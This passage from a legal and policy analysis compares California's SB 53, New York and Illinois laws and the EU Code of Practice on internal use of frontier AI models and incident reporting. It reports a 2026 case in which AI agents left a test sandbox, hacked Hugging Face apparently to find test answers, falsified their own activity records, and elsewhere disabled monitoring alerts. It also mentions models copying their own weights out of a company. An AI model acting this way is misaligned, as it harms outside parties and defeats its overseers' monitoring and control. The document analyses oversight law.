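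SB 53 does not require anyone at Cal OES to evaluate the summaries. The office "shall review" incident reports from developers, but its only express duties for summaries are to set up a confidential channel and protect what it receives. The act gives the office no power to demand the full assessment behind a summary. Staff could read a summary closely and ask the developer questions, but the developer would not have to answer.

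### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied California's internal-use summary requirement, including the three-month default and the developer's option to set another reasonable schedule. The states differ mainly in who receives the summaries and when the duty starts.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
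| Schedule | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Same | Same |
| Public-records exemption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summaries start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

Illinois's framework duty starts a year late, so Illinois law will not require developers to assess internal risks during 2027, although they must summarise any assessments they make. In practice, the frameworks they publish for California should commit them to making these assessments.

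New York's receiving office could be the most demanding of the three because it can make rules. It might, for instance, specify what a summary must contain or ask developers to confirm when they have made no assessment. However, New York may receive fewer summaries, because its act might not cover an unreleased model that a company trained and used only in other states.

### How California has run the channel in 2026

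California has set up an online portal that accepts the summaries, as well as critical safety incident reports from developers and the public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a web page of its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, links to the portal. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* also directs developers to it.

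The Cal OES page quotes section 22757.12(d) in full but gives no guidance on the length or detail of a summary, or on what counts as a reasonable schedule. It also omits how many summaries developers have filed and how many staff handle them. A developer that had followed the default schedule since 1 January 2026, and had an assessment to report each time, would have filed three summaries by early December.

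The best available indication of resources is an estimate from before the law passed. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) reports that the Assembly Appropriations Committee expected Cal OES's continuing costs under the bill to depend mainly on staffing and possibly reach the low millions of dollars a year. That figure covered receiving the summaries, reviewing incident reports, writing the annual reports and adopting any regulations. Setting up the incident-reporting system could also bring significant one-off costs.

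These sums are small for Cal OES. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review put the governor's proposed 2026–27 budget for the agency at $3 billion, with 1,914 positions for work including disaster recovery, emergency communications and homeland security. A few million dollars could pay for a small specialist team, but the estimate did not show how many of its staff would work on the summaries or whether they would have expertise in AI.

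## What does the EU Code of Practice require, and does it reach unreleased models?

Signatories of the EU Code must give a regulator a much fuller account of internal use than the state laws require, but most of it is due only when a model reaches the EU market. Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether the AI Act, on which the Code is based, covers a model that never reaches that market.

### How the Code relates to the AI Act

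Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers ("providers" in the Act) of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models and their physical infrastructure secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the state laws' threshold. According to a European Commission FAQ, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before its training ends.

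The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns these duties into ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text. Developers that sign the Code promise to follow the measures, while those that don't must still comply with Article 55 and persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

Signing the Code gives a developer some legal benefit but no immunity. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers written before the Code was final, says that following the Code would not create a legal presumption of compliance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may still take a developer's commitments into account when monitoring the developer or setting a fine. The Code also cannot widen the Act, and where it uses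 a term that the Act defines, the Act's definition prevails.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list. Meta had not signed by late July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

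The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk, so the chapter probably has no practical effect yet for many of the 22 signatories.

### What the AI Office can do since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it for the first year. The Commission also promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Both the enforcement delay and this leniency ended on 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

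The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists the AI Office's current powers. The office can request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that evaluations can include access to source code. Refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine, according to TNW's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

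For internal use, the powers to demand information and test models matter most. A model that was never on sale cannot be withdrawn from the market, though the developer's other products could be.

The Commission says it will start with "technical compliance dialogues", the discussions it has held with developers since 2025, and use formal powers if those are not enough. It also has few staff for this work. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, 38 of them in its AI safety team. A year earlier, the chairs of the chapter had recommended 100 for that team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the whole office in the 2027 budget.

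Since the Code appeared, the EU has amended the AI Act through a package known as the AI Omnibus. The main changes described in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) are later dates for the rules on high-risk AI systems and a ban, from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the package did not change the new enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

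### Assessing a model while staff are using it

The Code's glossary defines the use of a model as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors", so a developer's own use counts. "Model" generally covers the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. The developer must therefore include a helpful-only version that only employees can use when it assesses the model's risks.

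Measure 1.2 requires signatories to assess and mitigate risk "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. They do this mainly through "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that they choose and justify in their framework. The Code suggests defining these points by training compute, stage of development, user access or "affordances", meaning the tools and permissions available to the model. A developer might test a model's hacking ability halfway through training, again when staff outside the research team get access, and again before an agent based on the model is allowed to start training runs. It could instead test once a month, regardless of access or permissions, if it could justify that choice.

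The Code has stricter rules for a full assessment, in which the developer identifies and analyses each systemic risk, decides whether it is acceptable and adds safeguards if it is not. The evaluations must be rigorous and, with some exceptions, include work by independent outsiders. But the Code requires a full assessment only before the developer places the model on the market and when it must update its Model Report. A signatory could give a new model to its whole workforce after running only automated tests, provided that the results were not worrying and its framework required nothing more.

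Unlike the state laws, Measure 4.2 limits internal use. Signatories may proceed with the development, marketing "and/or" use of a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, signatories must take measures to make them acceptable before proceeding. The listed steps are to keep the model off the market or withdraw it, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. The list does not include suspending internal use, although the general rule seems to require it when nothing else would make the risks acceptable.

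This limit's weakness is that developers set the criteria themselves. Under Measure 4.1, each signatory defines "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of capability such as being able to automate a junior researcher's job. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The signatory also decides which safeguards each tier requires and how much remaining risk is acceptable. It must justify these choices to the AI Office and include a safety margin for errors such as tests that underestimate the model or safeguards that someone switches off. However, the Code sets no numerical standard for judging whether the tiers are too lenient.

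### Insiders, human and artificial

Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models against theft and unauthorised access, including by insiders. The Code counts AI models as possible insiders alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. One of its examples is a model that copies its own weights out of the company.

An appendix specifies the protections. For unreleased weights, signatories must keep a register of every device and location that stores a copy, encrypt the copies, and review who has software access at least every six months. They must run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably gain, access to read or change the weights. They must also run models inside sandboxes (closed environments that limit what code can affect) and check training data for signs of tampering. A signatory may replace any of these methods with another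 that achieves the same objective, and may phase the protections in as its models become more capable. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

These rules protect the weights better than they control what staff do with the model. An engineer who can only send prompts to a helpful-only version has no access to its weights, so the requirement for background checks might not apply. That engineer's use would instead fall under the Code's general duty to adopt appropriate safety mitigations, which lets the developer choose the safeguard. The Code's examples include monitoring inputs and outputs and limiting access to vetted users.

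### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. A signatory can satisfy the main measure by following a standard arrangement, as appropriate to its risks. Under this arrangement, a board committee oversees risk management, and the executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates. At least one executive who does not run research or products supports and monitors them. Someone such as a head of internal audit reports to the board on whether the arrangement works.

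This separation helps with internal use, because the research chief who wants staff to have a new model is also its main user. The Code also requires adequate money, staff and computing power for the people managing risk, and a "healthy risk culture". It lists possible signs of one, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against employees who take concerns to the authorities.

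### What the Model Report must contain

The Model Report is the AI Office's most direct source of information on internal use. Measure 7.1 requires it to describe how the model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in developing, overseeing or evaluating models. If a developer's engineers had used a model to write training code for its successor, or to flag suspicious behaviour by other AI agents, the developer would have to disclose that in the report.

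Measure 7.1 also requires a description of the versions that the developer is using or selling, with the differences in their safeguards and risks. A developer whose staff used a version without biological-weapons filters would have to disclose that version alongside the public one. Other measures require the report to describe:

- all safety mitigations and their limitations;
- the security measures, and how they protect against the threats the developer has identified;
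- how the developer decided to proceed with developing, selling or using the model;
- how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

The Code does not require developers to report the number of employees with access or statistics on misuse that monitoring has caught. A developer could describe internal use accurately in a few paragraphs.

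Measure 7.6 requires an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case that the risks are acceptable. Possible grounds include new training, new tools, a near miss or a material change in how people use the model. So letting a chatbot model supervise other AI agents inside the company could require an update. But as Kwon and Casper point out, developers decide for themselves what is material.

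The deadlines for updating model reports are also looser for changes that stay in-house. If a developer deliberately changes a model and offers the new version to customers, it must finish updating the report before the release. If only staff get the new version, it has "a reasonable amount of time". Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, but only for models on the market.

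### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

Signatories send the AI Office their complete frameworks and Model Reports, but the public gets much less information. Signatories may redact a Model Report sent to the Office only where national security law requires it.

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full text, within five business days of the company's final approval | Summary, if necessary |
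| Model Report | Full text by the time the model is on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim report | Summary, if necessary |
| How the developer has used the model to build, oversee or evaluate models | Part of the Model Report | Not among the required contents of the summary |
| Updates to either document | Within five business days of final approval | Updated summary, if necessary |
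| Detailed records of evaluations, safeguards and key decisions | On request | No duty to publish |

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The measure does not specify when publication is necessary or who decides, so the developer makes the first judgement. One could argue that outside researchers always help to assess risk, which would make publication the norm. A developer could answer that publication adds nothing because the AI Office already has the full report.

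A developer that does publish may remove anything that would "undermine the effectiveness of safety and/or security mitigations", as well as commercially sensitive details. It does not have to mark or explain what it has removed. The published version of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards. The developer does not have to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one already put through the process.

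### The case for covering models that stay in-house

A developer that plans to sell a model in the EU must manage its risks during development, and the Code's duties over the model's lifecycle clearly cover that period. It is disputed whether the Code also covers a model that the developer uses but has not placed on the market, and perhaps never will. Pistillo sets out the arguments on both sides and leans towards the view that it does.

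His main argument depends on the Act's distinction between an AI model and an AI system. The system is the model together with the software that makes it usable, such as a coding agent with access to a company's files. The argument then has three steps:

1. Under Article 3(11), a company puts a system "into service" if it supplies the system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". Giving a coding agent to employees in a Dublin office would meet that definition.
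2. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, deals with a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service. The model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
3. Article 55 applies to models with systemic risk that are on the market, so it applies to the model inside the coding agent.

Companies rarely use a bare model, because a model needs an interface, tools and permissions to be useful for programming or research. These additions make it part of a system, so the argument, if right, covers nearly all serious internal use within the EU.

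Under an exception in Recital 97, a developer's obligations for a model don't apply if it uses the model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But the next sentence, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". In its early questions and answers, the Commission read the two sentences together to mean that the exception is not available for models with systemic risk. This strongly supports coverage, because almost all the models at issue here are in that class.

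### The objections, and the replies to them

The simplest objection to applying the Act to internal use comes from Article 2(1)(a), which defines the Act's scope. It covers companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Legislators seem to have deliberately left out internal use of models. Article 3(10) also defines making a model available on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", which most people would not take to include giving a tool to one's own staff.

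Pistillo first replies that another EU law, on products linked to deforestation, defines commercial activity to include use in a company's own business. He concedes that reading the AI Act the same way would remove most of the difference between placing a product on the market and putting it into service. His better reply is that recital 97 treats a model inside an internal system as on the market. Without that recital, he adds, the Act would cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

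A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. Pistillo relies on this rule when he rejects a broad research exemption that another recital seems to offer. A court could apply the same rule against his argument here and hold that recital 97 stretches "placing on the market" further than the articles allow.

A related problem is that Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before it is on the market. AI companies use their unreleased models largely for research and development. Supporters of coverage can reply that recital 97 limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of such activities. This reply is stronger when staff also use the model to write code for commercial products or to do legal and personnel work. Supporters can also reply that the exclusion ends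 once the model counts as being on the market, but this assumes that internal use can put a model on the market, which is the point in dispute.

Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts systems and models that a company has "specifically developed" and put to use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. This wording makes the exemption narrow, and a general-purpose model that employees use for many tasks would not qualify. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers once a system is in service.

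The Act does not define scientific or product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation. Under that regulation, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research aims to develop or improve a product. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific, while using a model to help the company use its chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

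A model built only to automate AI research is harder to classify as commercial or scientific. If its discoveries go into the next commercial model, its purpose looks commercial, but some of its work might be basic science not aimed at any product. Pistillo accepts that the line is blurred. The chemicals analogy is also weak on scale, because a project as large as the Large Hadron Collider can still be scientific.

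Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity from the AI Act until the model or system is placed on the market or put into service. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident involved an unreleased OpenAI model and happened while OpenAI was running an internal evaluation. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the think tank cep, concluded that Article 2(8) excluded the activity and that Article 55's security and reporting duties applied only to models on the market.

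Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), however, reads Article 2(8) as an exemption that ends when a system is put into service, which includes supplying it for the company's own use. On this reading, planning, training and fine-tuning are exempt, but the internal use that follows is not. The argument is strong for a coding agent that hundreds of employees use every day, but weaker for the case cep discussed, because evaluating an unreleased model is testing in the ordinary sense of the word.

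Article 55 refers to risks that may stem from the "development" of a model. In its early questions and answers, the Commission concluded that some duties apply before release despite Article 2(8), but it was discussing models "intended for" the market. Its conclusion therefore gives little support for applying those duties to a model that the developer plans to keep internal.

A company may also avoid the Act by keeping a model out of Europe. Article 3(11) requires use "in the Union", so a model that only employees in San Francisco could use would probably not count as put into service in the EU. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, and Pistillo suggests that sending an internal system's research results to European staff could be enough. But that provision covers systems, and it would not obviously bring the model within Article 55, because recital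 97 requires the developer to have marketed the system or put it into service.

### What the Commission has said and done

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models partly support covering unreleased models. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market include internal use that is "essential for providing a product or service" to others or that affects people's rights in the EU. A model that writes most of the production code for a developer's paid service, as Claude did at Anthropic by August 2026, is arguably essential to that service. A model used only for safety research might not meet the test.

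The example is narrower than the Commission's earlier position, under which even inessential internal use of a model with systemic risk could count. The Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, though they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act.

The Commission's conduct in 2026 has not settled the question. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, the law firm CMS doubted in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that the EU had authority over a model unavailable there. CMS thought Anthropic could probably rely on the exemption for research before release. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesperson nevertheless said that the EU would ensure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once enforcement began,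 but he did not explain the legal basis.

The Commission held talks with OpenAI and Anthropic after the Hugging Face break-in and other hacking incidents, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI later filed an EU incident report about a different case, in which its agents took over a German wiki. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that neither side had publicly addressed whether Article 55 covered those agents. The filing is not an admission that the Act applied, because a company can file a report to be cautious or cooperative.

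The case for coverage is strongest when employees in the EU use a frontier model for everyday commercial work, and weakest when a developer tests a model or uses it for research entirely outside Europe. In between, the result depends on how much weight a court would give to recital 97.

### What an outsider would learn

Suppose a developer notifies the Commission on 1 March that a new model will pass the threshold, gives it to staff on 1 May and releases it in the EU on 1 July. The AI Office knows from March that the model is coming and should have the developer's framework before staff start using it. It may also learn more through informal discussions, which the Commission expects to begin early in development.

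On the usual view that the model reaches the market at release, the Model Report is due on 1 July. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit an interim report on that date instead. The interim report must justify the decision to proceed but need not describe internal use. The developer could provide that description on 22 July, almost twelve weeks after its staff got the model. The public might then see a summary that describes the risks and safeguards in general terms but does not mention the two months of internal use.

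The AI Office may receive no Model Report for a model that the developer never releases. Kwon and Casper identify the framework as the main document on such models, and it describes the developer's methods in general terms. Two other disclosures could give the AI Office clues. The framework must estimate when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached so far, and reports on released models must mention plans to use other AI models in their development.

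If the Act does cover internal use, a Model Report would be due when the system containing the model went into service in the EU, and the AI Office would learn how staff were using the model and which safeguards were missing. The office could also ask to test the version staff used. Which version is tested matters. The EU's cybersecurity agency has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, but TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which configuration the agency received. The public would still depend on Measure 10.2 for information, and a developer that saw no need to publish a summary could avoid disclosing even that the model exists.

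## When a model causes an incident inside a company, who must be told?

In California, a frontier developer of any size must tell Cal OES about a "critical safety incident" involving any of its frontier models, including unreleased ones. The definition of such an incident is narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, and California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it.

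### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Weight theft or tampering: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury.
- Catastrophic harm: harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
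- Deception: a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report before anyone has been harmed. If a thief copied the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would have to tell Cal OES only if at least one person was hurt as a result. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 bill analysis, *SB 53*, shows that legislators narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm" to address opponents' concerns.

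SB 53's whistleblower protections use a broader definition. Weight theft also counts if it damages property, and the model need not be a frontier model. But that definition only helps determine which employees are protected and doesn't add to what their employer must report.

### Deadlines and contents

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, in force | Any critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it |
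| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| All three states | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
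| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds California defines require harm to have happened. The rule therefore matters mainly when an emergency is ongoing, or when a deceptive model has not yet hurt anyone but soon might.

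California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident", but SB 53 does not specify whether that means discovering the event or realising that it meets the definition. The New York State Senate's text is clearer, because a company that had the relevant facts could not delay the deadline by putting off a formal decision about whether they amounted to an incident.

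An incident report in California must give the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, why the incident qualifies for reporting, and whether it was "associated with internal use of a frontier model". The last item should let Cal OES count internal incidents separately. But the developer does not have to state which safeguards were in place, which had failed or which it had switched off.

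Members of the public can also report incidents, so a company that a model attacked could presumably file its own report, but Cal OES would not have to review it.

New York copied California's four definitions word for word, and Illinois follows the same template. New York's office will have more freedom than Cal OES to share what it receives. It may pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. Cal OES has no express power to forward the summaries.

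The Code requires more detail than the states do. Signatories must track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must also analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or that the model got around.

### What happened in July 2026

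On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the break-in happened during one of its own model evaluations. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the evaluation measured how good the models were at hacking, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay in a closed test environment, but they reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test.

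Accounts differ on how many models took part. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) counts two, while KQED cites a Bloomberg report of three. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and mentioned a more capable model that it had not released. OpenAI's page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which it has updated since July, attributes the intrusion primarily to a "highly capable, internal-only research model".

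Many copies of these models were running as agents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state's later lawsuit alleges about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the research nonprofit METR found agents had falsified some records of their own activity.

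Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's announcement, Constantin reports. Their models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

### Did OpenAI have to tell California?

According to Constantin, Politico reported that the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules. Cal OES took the same view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. As quoted, Snow did not say which element was missing. The statute supports this conclusion for three of the four kinds of incident it covers, but the fourth is arguable.

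SB 53 requires a report of weight theft or loss of control only if it causes injury or death. No public account describes anyone being hurt, so neither category applies, even though OpenAI did lose control of its models in the everyday sense when they left a closed environment and attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test.

The catastrophic harm category does not apply because the harm was too small. The models behaved in one of the listed ways, but a catastrophic risk presumably materialises only when it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

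Property damage could in principle reach that figure without physical destruction, because SB 53 counts "tangible or intangible property", which could include datasets, software and trade secrets. However, the law requires "damage to, or loss of" property, and a company still has its data after an intruder copies it. Even if lost confidentiality counted as damage, no public information suggests that five datasets and the cost of cleanup came close to $1 billion. Any fall in the value of Hugging Face's shares would not count.

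OpenAI's incident might have fallen under the deception category, which requires neither injury nor property damage. METR's finding about falsified records is evidence that agents deceived their developer. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to pass a test and that most of what they did was ordinary hacking rather than deception. That reply would not excuse the falsified records if the agents used them to avoid OpenAI's monitoring.

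SB 53's exception for evaluations is also narrower than some reporting implies. It covers only deception that subverts the developer's controls, and only when that deception occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED writes that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", but OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test with the filters off encourages a model to defeat any controls it encounters, but the controls around the test were not part of the exercise. Because the exception applies only to deception, a death during a test would be reportable like any other.

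The hardest element to judge is whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". It arguably did, because hundreds of agents evaded their developer's control and attacked an outside company, and similar behaviour aimed at a hospital network or a power company could do far more damage. But these agents were trying to get test answers and did limited harm, which is weak evidence that they would cause a disaster. SB 53 doesn't specify what the risk must have increased from, or by how much. If OpenAI already believed that its models could do this, it might argue that the incident revealed no increase.

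Cal OES's conclusion is therefore defensible, but it could have reached a different one. A cautious developer could have filed a report anyway, with little risk of publicity, because these reports are exempt from the public records law. But the report must explain why the incident qualifies. OpenAI would have had to tell the state in writing that its model had demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which few companies would volunteer to do.

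Deception could be easier to establish outside a test. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's complaint cites an early October disclosure in which OpenAI said it had found that agents in internal use "were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring". If agents did this during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations could not apply, though the state would still have to show deception and increased catastrophic risk. If researchers only found that agents could do it, there may have been no incident to report.

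### Is a model under test in "internal use"?

A developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" a frontier model, whether or not testing counts as internal use. That classification does affect how the developer fills in the report's internal-use field, and whether the confidential summaries and the framework's section on internal use must cover the risks of testing.

The wording of SB 53 somewhat supports the view that testing a model is different from using it internally. The definition of catastrophic risk lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" separately, and testing an unfinished model fits most naturally under development. The requirement to review safeguards before using a model "extensively internally" also seems to be about staff relying on the model for their work.

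But running a model inside the company is using it in the ordinary sense of the word. New York also originally defined deployment as use, with an exception for evaluation that would have been unnecessary if evaluation were not a kind of use. That definition is only modest evidence of what the phrase means, because New York has since repealed it and it never bound California.

The purpose of the rules favours including tests like OpenAI's. A model that answers a list of questions on an isolated computer poses little danger, but hundreds of agents working for days on a company's network can do the same damage whether their task is a test or a real job. Tests may be riskier if the developer has removed the filters. "Associated with" is also a loose phrase, so a developer reporting such an incident should probably answer yes.

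If testing does not count as internal use, a developer could describe the risks of its engineers' coding agents in its confidential summaries to Cal OES every three months but leave out the risk of losing control of an evaluation. OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation.

### Would New York, Illinois or the EU have required a report?

New York's and Illinois's rules were not yet in force in July. If they had been, the result under New York's act would have been the same because its definitions are identical. Three kinds of incident would have been ruled out, and deception would have been arguable. The act would have applied only if the models had some link to the state. Illinois defines catastrophic risk in the same way, so the result there should be the same.

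OpenAI knew of its models' involvement by 21 July at the latest, so if the incident had qualified, a report would have been due by 24 July in New York and by 5 August in California. New York's deadline might have come earlier, because its 72 hours start once a developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, even if the developer has not yet drawn that conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

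New York's earlier text, from June 2025, would probably have covered the incident. It covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It did not require the model to have deceived anyone, although OpenAI could still have disputed that the risk had increased.

The Code's definition fits the Hugging Face break-in much better than California's does. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days if their model led to it directly or indirectly, whether or not it caused injury or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI, which has signed the Code, would have had to report the break-in by 26 July at the latest. However, OpenAI could argue that the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident does not list cybersecurity breaches and that the Code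 cannot widen the Act, so a breach counts only if it also causes one of the harms in the Act, such as serious harm to property.

A larger question is whether the Act covered the models at all. cep argues that the Act excludes the testing of an unreleased model, but this argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. The exclusion would not apply if OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU, and the Code treats a version with its filters off as the same model. OpenAI might then have owed the AI Office a report on GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack, even if the Act did not cover the research model that did most of the damage. The AI Office could not yet have enforced that duty, however.

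### What the public learned, and from whom

No frontier AI law appears to have required any of the public disclosures about the July incidents. Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI chose to identify its own models as the cause. Anthropic and Meta also made their own disclosures. KQED cites a statement to Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but SB 53 would not have made any such report public.

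OpenAI also chose to publish a technical report on 26 August, from which Axios learned about the missed warning signs. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, enough access to write an independent account. Mission Local reports that the company let the researchers examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

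Voluntary disclosure left out other incidents. Reuters, not OpenAI, first revealed that the company's agents had taken over a German website in May, according to Mission Local. The largest gap emerged through the attorney general's investigation. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI, and the state sued the company on 16 November. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times. It had made only 27 of those incidents public.

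These figures are allegations, and the incidents may have varied greatly in seriousness. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to its detailed published reports. Still, if the complaint is right, the public knew about at most a third of the incidents OpenAI had counted. The state learned of the rest by investigating under its general legal powers. Xinhua describes claims for unfair competition and public nuisance, but none for failing to report a critical safety incident.

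The annual reports that Cal OES must produce from 2027 may not fill the gap, because they will cover only critical safety incidents that it has reviewed. Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face break-in was not a critical safety incident, so California's first report could leave it out. New York's reports start a year after California's.

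## What have developers published about their own use of models?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published rules on the risks of using their own models, but the rules are general and leave much to the companies' judgement. Google DeepMind expressly exempts internal use from the safeguards against misuse that it requires before release. The fullest accounts of internal use are in documents that the companies publish voluntarily, especially Anthropic's risk reports, and in reviews by outside researchers who have seen unpublished material.

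### Separate documents for the law and for company policy

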